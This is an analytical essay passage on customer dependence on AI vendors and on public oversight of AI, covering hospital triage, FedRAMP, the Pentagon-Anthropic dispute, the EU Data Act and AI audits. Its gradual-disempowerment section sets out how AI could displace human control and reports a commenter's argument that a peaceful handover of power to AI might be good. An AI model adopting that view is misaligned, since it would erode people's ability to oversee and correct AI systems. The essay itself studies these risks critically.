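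Customers of the largest records vendor were more likely than other hospitals to test models locally for accuracy and bias. Lock-in probably didn't cause this, because large hospitals and members of hospital chains also tested more, and they have more money and staff. Using the 2023 survey, Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had built their own models. Hospitals that build their own models depend less on a vendor, but they also employ people who know how to test models, and the survey can't show which of these explains the extra testing. Cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody requires the checks may also discourage hospitals from testing, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025).

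Together, these studies offer stronger evidence that dependent customers stop punishing a vendor than that they stop checking it. The US government's experience with a Microsoft cloud service, which the news organisation ProPublica investigated, followed that pattern.

FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services, began examining Microsoft's GCC High in 2020. Its reviewers wanted diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but said they never got the detail they needed. In October 2023 FedRAMP ended the review. Agencies could adopt GCC High while it was being reviewed, and by then the Justice Department had been using it for more than three years and could not easily stop. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer sided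 with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work.

A new team of reviewers looked at two of the services in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on December 26, with a warning about unknown risks. One reason, according to an internal summary, was that refusing would affect agencies already using the product. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. The company also said it had met the authorisation's conditions.

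The outside assessors were not fully independent either, because Microsoft had hired and paid them. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two assessment firms had privately admitted they could not get enough information. One of them, Kratos, denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. In a later article about federal purchases of AI, ProPublica warned that agencies still rely on assessors paid by the companies they assess.

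FedRAMP's reviewers kept checking for more than four years, but the agencies' dependence on GCC High made it hard to act on what the reviewers found. Burnat and Davidson conclude that audits work at any level of lock-in, but they assume that the penalty stays the same however dependent customers are. If dependence halved the penalty in their worked example, the audit strength needed to eliminate harm would rise from 0.42 to 1.02, above the 1.0 of an audit that catches the vendor every time.

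## From dependent customers to public oversight of advanced AI

A hospital group that stops checking its triage model puts its own patients at risk, and it also leaves other people without information they could have used. A regulator or another hospital might have learned of a fault from its reports. Some critics of AI vendors go further and argue that widespread dependence weakens public oversight, meaning the ability of governments, courts, researchers and the public to find faults in AI systems and have them corrected or stopped. The argument has four premises:

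1. Public oversight relies partly on customers who notice faults, report them and can refuse a system.
2. Locked-in customers do this less.
3. Governments are customers of the vendors they regulate.
4. The more depends on a system, the more it costs to restrict or stop it.

If all four premises are true, a society that relies on a few vendors will be slower to notice when something goes wrong with advanced AI and less able to respond. This could happen even if every vendor acted in good faith. But each premise is a matter of degree and faces a serious objection.

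### What regulators learn from customers

Drug trials can miss rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports from doctors and patients after approving a medicine. Random tests can also miss an AI model's rare faults. Users' complaints have similarly helped expose problems with AI, including OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o and the faults in Claude in August 2025.

Regulators also have powers, and a few large vendors may be easier to supervise than thousands of users. Suppose three vendors supply triage models to 6,000 hospitals, and a regulator has 60 inspectors. It could assign 20 inspectors to each vendor, but only one to every 100 hospitals. If the inspectors found a fault in a model, the vendor could correct it at once in every hospital that uses it.

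This is a good reason to think concentration can help oversight, at least for faults inspectors can find at the vendor's offices. Other faults appear only in use. A model might rank patients well in general but badly at one hospital where nurses write their notes in an unusual shorthand. Marciniak (2026) adds in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that when an employer depends on a proprietary system, regulators may be unable to inspect parts of it. The data, the documentation and the people who understand them may be spread across several companies, each with its own contract.

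Outside researchers have a related problem. Marciniak points out that universities without large computing resources often cannot reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its best models, and some depend on computing credits from the companies they would be evaluating. The paper is a review that uses examples to test how such effects arise, so it does not measure how much less regulators and researchers learn as a result.

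### How many customers need to stay alert

Burnat and Davidson's model gives a reason why locked-in customers would monitor less, although evidence from real hospitals supports it only weakly. The effect on the public depends on how many customers stop monitoring. Suppose 100 hospital groups use the same triage model, and each group that monitors it has a 3 per cent chance of finding a given fault within a year.

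| Groups that monitor the model | Chance that at least one finds the fault |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 20 | 46% |

Even if half the groups stopped checking, the others would probably still find the fault. But the figures in the table hold only if the groups search independently. If they all ran the same test, perhaps one that the vendor supplied, 100 groups would find little more than one would. The group that finds the fault must also tell somebody, and it may prefer not to if it fears a lawsuit from patients.

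Trapped customers can also organise, as farmers did over repairs. An association of 100 hospital groups could collect $300 from each member to fund the $30,000 review that no single group thought worthwhile, then publish the results under its own name.

Organising by customers works best when a fault in the AI system harms the customers themselves. A landlord who uses an AI system to screen tenants may still fill every flat if the system wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. The rejected applicants are not the vendor's customers and may never learn why they were turned down. Making it easier to switch vendors would not help these applicants, because the landlord can already switch and has no reason to.

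### When the government is the customer

A government that relies on a vendor may hesitate to punish it. FedRAMP, for example, authorised Microsoft's GCC High partly because federal agencies already used it. However, a government can ban a vendor's products or pass a law against them, which no hospital can do. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 tested the limits of that power.

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Yet until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Although the Pentagon had chosen four vendors, it depended on one of them for its most sensitive work.

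Anthropic prohibited two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), using dates from the later court opinion, reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that the company accept such a term by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26.

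The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. Besides threatening to ban Claude, the government had threatened to make Anthropic supply its tools under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, according to NPR text preserved in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Expands Context on Anthropic-Pentagon Feud*.

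In March the Pentagon formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier on security grounds. Its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. But the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a contradiction the company raised in court, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. US forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran after the ban (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*).

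### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington notes that a federal court in California had already suspended one of the designations on March 26. The final rulings came a month apart:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
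| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| What the Pentagon may do | Stop buying Claude and choose another vendor | Keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |
| View of its motive | It punished Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it | It acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The California judge, Rita Lin, accepted that a customer may reject a vendor's terms. But she ruled that the government could not turn a contract dispute into a campaign that extended to contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

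The opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) focuses on the vendor's power over its product. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would work as intended. The law in question covers sabotage and other manipulation of a product that would deny or disrupt its use.

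The hospital group has a similar worry about its triage model, but the Pentagon was able to act on its own. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) defended this kind of customer control in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

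The government maintained that the two designations were separate actions, so its defeat in California did not decide the case in Washington (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

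### How hard it was to replace Claude

A source close to Palantir, the defence company that hosted Claude on military networks, told Scientific American in March that swapping one model for another was simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, expected the rest of the transition to be much slower, because staff had to remove Claude from each system separately and its replacement needed security approval. Kahn also worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would miss the different mistakes of a new model.

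The 180-day deadline expired on September 2. Eight days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, including everything on Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying the Maven work had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). A former official told the BBC that such tools were not "plug and play" and that removing them would be painful. The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

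The whole move took about seven months, much less than the 32 months Tesco expects to need to leave VMware. Kahn's description suggests it was faster partly because the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software than as an agent that carried out tasks on its own, so less of its other software had to change. The Pentagon was also acting on a president's order, and several vendors were eager to take over the work. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the ban.

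Nobody has published an independent comparison of the work before and after the change. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that dropping Claude had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had an interest in describing the move as a success. One anonymous official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference on the military platform, which didn't allow agents or API access.

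Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. A customer with several working replacements has more control over all its vendors. The government had enough power to confront a vendor it depended on, even in wartime, although it had to keep using the product during the dispute. A small country's health ministry would probably find such a confrontation much harder.

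### More control for the customer, fewer limits on use

The Pentagon gained practical control by removing a vendor that could refuse some of its requests. This did not necessarily give the public any oversight, because the limits the Pentagon rejected restricted what it could do to other people.

The Pentagon argued that elected governments make the law and a private company should not add rules of its own. This is a serious democratic argument, since nobody elected Anthropic. The company had also already loosened its terms once for national security work. Amodei replied that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

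But "lawful" uses may include some that legislators never considered. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) noted that existing law on mass surveillance does not account for AI, and that the Pentagon can already collect information such as social media posts and concealed-carry permits. Suppose an analyst can read 50 people's files in a day and a model can read 5 million. A law that lets the analyst read them may have seemed harmless mainly because there were so few analysts. Until Congress revisits such a law, a vendor's refusal may be one of the few limits on how the government uses its power.

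A vendor's refusal is still a poor substitute for public oversight. The people it protects cannot see the whole contract or enforce it, and the vendor can back down. Pettit would say that these people depend on the goodwill of the company or the military. However, pressure did have some effect on OpenAI, which at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility but added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public.

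The same conflict can arise in a hospital. If the hospital won the right to alter its triage model, it could correct how the model ranks chest pain, but it could also move patients with generous insurance up the queue. Patients need protection from both the vendor and the hospital, and giving the hospital more control provides only part of that protection.

So the case gives reason to worry about what a government will demand when it is also the customer, but little reason to fear that it will be too dependent on a vendor to confront it. The Pentagon used its power to get fewer restrictions on AI, though an agency responsible for privacy or safety might have wanted more. The courts were also cautious about intervening. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision and said it was reluctant to manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology during an active military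 conflict".

### Easy to control early, hard to control late

The British social scientist David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else has adapted to the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood how traffic affected cities and air, millions had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

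Dependence on an AI system can give a regulator good reason to leave it running despite a known fault. Suppose a fault in a triage model used by 300 hospitals causes 40 deaths a year, and the vendor needs three months to correct it. Leaving the model on during the repair would cause about ten deaths. In the model's first year, nurses still remember the old procedure, so suspending the model might cause two deaths through delay and confusion, and the regulator should suspend it. Ten years later, few nurses have ever sorted patients without the model. Suspending it might then cause 25 deaths, so the regulator should leave it on until the fault is corrected.

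In the tenth year, the vendor also knows that the regulator will not suspend the model. The regulator can still fine the vendor, but it can no longer credibly threaten suspension, which would probably have got the quickest response.

In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, listed reliance on a small number of outside suppliers among the main risks from AI. A survey published that year by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses reported by British financial firms, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three most common model suppliers made up 44 per cent of all those the firms named, and the three most common cloud suppliers made up 73 per cent.

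When banks share an AI vendor, one failure can affect them all at once. Suppose each vendor independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any month. If ten banks use ten different vendors, at least one bank will be affected in about 10 per cent of months, but almost never all ten together. If they all use one vendor, failures occur in only 1 per cent of months but affect every bank. The average number of banks affected per month is the same, but with ten vendors a regulator can stop one vendor's model while the other nine banks carry on.

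The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives regulators powers over the technology companies that supply banks. European supervisors can inspect companies that they class as critical to finance. Their first list, in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend their use of a supplier, but they must give the banks enough time to carry out their exit plans. How quickly a suspension can take effect therefore depends on how well the banks have prepared.

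This is indirect evidence about advanced AI, because financial regulators mostly worry that a supplier will break down or suffer a cyberattack. Collingridge's problem also arises when a system works as its maker intended but turns out to be harmful.

### Correcting a service without stopping it

Governments regulate water, electricity and banking without shutting them down. A regulator can limit a power company's prices, fine it, order it to replace a dangerous transformer or ask a court to appoint someone else to run it. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, administrators ran it with public money and its customers kept their gas and electricity. Dependence can even bring closer supervision, as when a town pays more attention to its water company than to businesses its residents could do without.

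Regulators also sometimes halt the use of an important product. In March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, aviation authorities around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX. American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months. Airlines lost a great deal of money, but they had other aircraft, and the MAX was still a small part of the world's fleet. The decision would have been far harder if the MAX had been the only airliner.

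AI vendors can also often correct a model without shutting it down, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier GPT-4o. Restoring an earlier version works when that version is safe and the vendor still has it. It would not have worked if the earlier GPT-4o had had the same fault, or if the fault had gone unnoticed for two years while customers rebuilt their procedures around the new version.

For a repair order to work, someone also has to know what to repair. An inspector can point to a cracked electrical transformer, but it is much harder to find the weights that make a model underestimate the seriousness of chest pain. The vendor may have to retrain the model and test it again, and the regulator needs enough access to judge whether the new version is better. Regulators can therefore still regulate a service that people depend on, but they need a substitute, a safe earlier version or a repair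 they can check.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about losing control of AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work and thought to function. As AI replaces that work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, which would also weaken their deliberate influence.

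A hospital has to negotiate with striking nurses because it cannot treat patients without them. If machines did the nursing, the nurses would still have the right to strike, but the hospital could ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a government funded mostly by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to represent its citizens well than one that depends on taxing their wages.

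The American economy depends on people as both workers and buyers. According to the paper, labour has received about 60 per cent of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending amounts to about 70 per cent of output. If AI did most of the work, wages would fall as a share of output, and people would have less to spend unless governments redistributed income. Companies might then respond less to what people wanted.

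Losses in one area could make it harder to resist losses in another. Voters might want to protect jobs, for example, but companies that profited from replacing workers would have more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the resulting policies could make those companies richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people unable to influence events at all, and perhaps unable to secure food and energy. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

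A locked-in customer depends too much on its vendor, but the problem in gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is that institutions depend too little on people. Even the hospital group has some influence over its vendor, because the vendor wants its fees. People would lose even that kind of influence if institutions no longer needed their work or money.

### Control by a vendor and control by nobody

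When customers lose practical control to a vendor, people at the vendor still have it. OpenAI's staff could decide to withdraw a flattering model, and Deere's managers could decide to release a repair tool. A court or regulator can give such people orders. Marciniak calls this kind of vendor power private governance, and sees the greatest risk to people's rights when a service is important and hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and cannot be effectively reviewed. The triage model could easily meet all four conditions, but a court or regulator could still identify its vendor and give the directors orders.

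In gradual disempowerment, people may lose control without anyone else gaining it. Suppose a hospital spends $100 on each emergency patient if nurses check every AI ranking, or $90 if they don't. Insurers send their patients to cheaper hospitals, so one hospital drops the checks, and the others follow to avoid losing business. Every hospital director might prefer to keep the checks, and the vendor might recommend them, but none of them could restore the checks across the industry alone.

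Replacing one vendor with five would not help those hospitals, because they would face the same pressure whichever model they used. The Pentagon's move to several models reduced its dependence on any one company but not on AI. A rule requiring every hospital to keep the checks would remove the pressure, provided the government could still enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that states, too, would come under pressure to cut people out of decisions. They also expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely.

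A vendor might have complete power over its model's weights and still feel unable to slow down, because its customers would move to a faster rival. If switching vendors were easier, customers would have more control over the vendor, but the vendor would have less freedom to be careful.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Institutions already serve many people whose work they do not need. Governments pay pensions to people who retired decades ago, partly because retired people vote. Norway has remained a democracy while earning enormous sums from oil. These examples suggest that a state need not neglect the people it can do without. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and Norway still needs its people to run its schools, hospitals and army. No state has yet been able to do without nearly all of its citizens' work, so these examples do not show how such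 a state would treat them.

Loyal AI systems might also help people protect their interests. If every voter had an assistant that explained a proposed law and warned about its effects, people might organise better. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could follow its designers' intentions, but they think this would not be enough. In the hospital example, every director's assistant could correctly advise dropping the checks, since any hospital that kept them would lose its patients. The assistants would help more if they could negotiate an agreement among all the hospitals to keep the checks, and the government allowed it.

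Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in the comments on Kulveit's (2025) forum post sharing *Gradual Disempowerment*. Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, but most other people became better off, and the aristocrats themselves did not necessarily become poorer. People could likewise keep their property and trade with AI systems that had different goals. Barnett added that AI systems may have interests that matter morally. If so, letting them grow more powerful could resemble letting children grow up and pursue their own aims.

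Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, asked what people could offer in such a trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, as retired people do now, and that the law would protect them. Individuals are already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most do not live in fear of it. Turner doubted that laws could bind superintelligent AI, and asked whether chimpanzees could have made a law to keep humans out of their habitat. Turner also expected AI systems to manage capital better than people and so eventually own nearly all of it.

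Both could be right about the money. Suppose people start with 90 units of wealth, which grows by 5 per cent a year, and AI systems start with 10 units, which grow by 10 per cent:

| | People's wealth | AI systems' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After 50 years | 1,032 | 1,174 | 47% |
| After 100 years | 11,835 | 137,806 | 8% |

After a century, people are more than 130 times richer but own only 8 per cent of everything. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment, and accept that people might live well during it. They worry more about absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable. If the price of land rose a thousandfold over the century, people with 130 times as much money could buy much less land than they could at the start.

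Barnett's case therefore depends on whether the law would keep protecting people's property and basic needs when they had little power to defend these themselves, and on whether AI systems can have experiences or interests of their own. Neither point justifies handing control to a vendor. A company that can alter a hospital's triage model without asking is still run by people, and the patients have just as much reason to want a say in what it does.

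## Ways to restore control and their costs

Lawmakers have done more to help customers leave a vendor than to help them inspect, change or refuse what it supplies. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers and owners of connected machines the right to the data those machines record. Customers can also run a model themselves, rely on outside auditors or negotiate a contract that gives them more control. Some of these remedies would make it harder to stop people from misusing AI.

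### What the EU Data Act lets customers take

A farmer in the EU can ask her tractor's manufacturer for the readings the tractor has recorded, free of charge, and can have the manufacturer send them to another company. Since September 12, 2026, manufacturers have also had to design new connected products so that users can access the data directly where feasible. The right covers raw and lightly processed readings, but not information the manufacturer derives from them, such as planting prescriptions.

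Cloud customers can start a switch with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete it, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. It must help the customer and the new vendor with the move and supply the data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains that foreign companies with EU customers have the same duties.

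The switching rules probably cover most AI services, although they were not written specifically for AI. According to RPC's *The EU Data Act is live* (2025), they cover software, platforms and infrastructure that customers use over the internet, and a triage model behind an API fits that description. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that providers have lighter duties for services custom-built for one customer. The hospital group's vendor might argue that fine-tuning makes the triage model custom-built, although it sells much the same service to other hospitals.

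The Act defines exportable data as the customer's inputs and outputs and the data generated by its use of the service, but excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. The log of rankings that nurses overruled, which is the one record the group could not recreate, probably qualifies, but the fine-tuned weights probably do not. Taylor Wessing also thinks that, except for basic infrastructure, the old provider does not have to make sure the exported data works at the new one. Switching was easier for telephone customers who could keep their toll-free numbers, because the numbers worked at the new company immediately.

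Until January 12, 2027, providers may charge only the direct costs of a switch, and after that they may not charge for it at all. They may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Suppose the hospital group pays $10,000 a month under a three-year contract and wants to leave after one year. If transferring its data costs $2,000 and the penalty is a quarter of the remaining $240,000, leaving costs $62,000 before the ban and $60,000 after it. The penalty must be proportionate, but the Act does not define "proportionate." According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it is also unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only have its data moved.

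The European Commission proposed loosening these rules in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. According to Taylor Wessing, custom-made services other than basic infrastructure would be exempt from most of the switching duties if the customer signed before September 12, 2025, because renegotiating old contracts could be expensive. Exemptions for smaller firms also appear in a copy of the Commission's questions and answers published by Cámara de España (2026). A hospital that signed for a heavily adapted service in August 2025 could lose rights it would have kept by signing in October.

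None of this is law yet. National governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The two then have to negotiate. Switching is one of the most disputed parts of the package, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The fee ban has not yet taken effect, so it is too early to tell whether the Act makes more customers leave.

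### Moving memories and agents

Individuals can move between chatbots without help from the law. ChatGPT lets them download their chat history as a file, and some assistants, including Claude, can import memories. To transfer them, the user asks the old assistant to write out everything it remembers and pastes the answer into the new one. This takes a few minutes, but the old assistant may leave things out, and the user has no complete list to check against.

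Shared standards help organisations more. Suppose the hospital group wants to use any of three models with 20 programs, such as its scan-booking and pharmacy systems. If each model needed its own connection to each program, engineers would have to build 60. With a common standard such as the Model Context Protocol, they would need one for each model and one for each program, or 23. Anthropic created this protocol and in December 2025 handed it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, so customers no longer depend on one vendor to maintain it.

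Many vendors also accept requests in the format that OpenAI's API uses. The programmer Simon Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by giving an existing tool a new address, key and model name (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The hospital group could connect a new triage model almost as quickly. It would still have to test the model on past patients and approve the agent's permissions again, which would take longer.

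### Running an open-weight model

A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can have all four abilities. It can test the model however it likes, retrain it, keep the same version for years and continue using it if the developer closes. The model will usually be a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score:

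| Model on December 3, 2026 | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | 177 |

The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The gap has not obviously been closing. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Ergo was 175 days behind at its release.

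A four-month lag in open-weight models matters little to a customer whose current model is already old. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after releasing it. If open-weight models take four months to catch up, a hospital using Opus 4.1 would have had about eight months to test an open-weight replacement of similar general ability. The hospital would still need its own tests, because a general score doesn't show how well a model ranks emergency patients.

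The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even with each weight rounded to fit in half a byte, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the hospital group would need ten of them just to hold the model. A server usually has eight of these processors, so the group would need two servers, plus a spare if the emergency department cannot do without the model.

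Few hospitals would save money by running the model themselves. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, so summarising a 2,000-token record in 200 tokens costs 0.6 cents, and 10 million records cost $60,000. If a hospital group's own servers and engineers cost $750,000 a year, it would have to summarise more than 125 million records a year before running the model itself became cheaper. A smaller open-weight model might run on one processor and be good enough for routine letters.

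Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is a cheaper compromise. If several companies host the same weights, the group can change hosts and keep its model. If the group has its own copy of a small LoRA correction, it can also use that at any host that supports it, though not with another vendor's model. A host can still change how it runs the model, but the group can download the published weights and compare their answers with the host's.

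Software for managing models can create a new dependence. A company with several models needs a program that controls which staff and agents may use each one and records what they do. Broadcom launched such a product, VMware Private AI Cloud, in 2026. CISPE's *European customers risk renewed lock-in and price rises* (2026) warned that Broadcom includes AI features in the platform's price now but will charge for them separately once customers can't easily leave. CISPE is a complainant whose members sell competing services, but its prediction is plausible because open weights don't help a customer move the permissions, logs and agent connections stored in the management software. A hospital could reduce the risk by checking every year that it can start its model without that software.

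### Auditors that vendors hire

Most customers will never examine a model's weights, so they depend on someone else to do it. Illinois has passed the first state law that requires independent audits of the largest AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026.

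| | Illinois law (SB 315) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes | No |
| When does it start? | Yearly audits from January 1, 2028 | Companies hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Who hires the auditor? | The developer | The developer |
| Rules on conflicts of interest | No financial interest in each other, and no pay that depends on the result | None |
| Who receives the findings? | Regulators and the public, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |

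The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may make them read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must also have relevant technical expertise. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to please the developer, as did the assessors Microsoft paid during the federal review of its cloud service. The developer can also remove trade secrets and security details before it sends the report to the state, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

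The audit would also do little for the hospital group. It checks whether a developer follows the law and its own published plan for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model. A triage fault that killed 40 patients a year, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

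The White House accord calls for an auditor to assess whether a company's safety controls work, including controls against models that break into other systems. Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed on deadlines in December, but set no deadline for finishing an audit (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if no audit is finished in 2027.

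Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment or what independence requires (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to judge them. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

Auditors whom everybody trusts may be hard to find. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on AI risk. Government inspectors would not depend on vendors' fees, but they might depend on politicians. According to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), staff at the US government's AI testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House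 office. Such an arrangement matters more when the government is also a major customer of the companies its staff test.

### A right to repair AI

Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the AI-testing organisation Humane Intelligence, proposes a right to repair AI modelled on the farmers' campaign. In a talk described by TEDxTallinn, Chowdhury argues that everyone should be able to report problems, patch AI systems or even retrain them for their own purposes. Collins, Redström and Rozendaal make a related proposal in their design paper *The Right to Contestation*. They treat challenging an automated decision as a descendant of repair, since people have often repaired things to reject bad design.

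Existing laws mostly offer a right to challenge a decision. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists several, including a right under the EU's AI Act to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. From January 2027, people in Colorado who suffer an adverse decision can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". None of these laws requires a way to stop the system. A patient might have her place in the queue reconsidered while the model kept ranking the next patient in the same way.

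Hospitals, banks and airlines often encounter an AI failure before the model's developer does, as *The Law of Stop* points out, so they have good reason to want diagnostic tools. A list for the triage model, like the one in the FTC's proposed order against Deere, might include:

- the exact model version and settings behind each answer
- a dated record of changes
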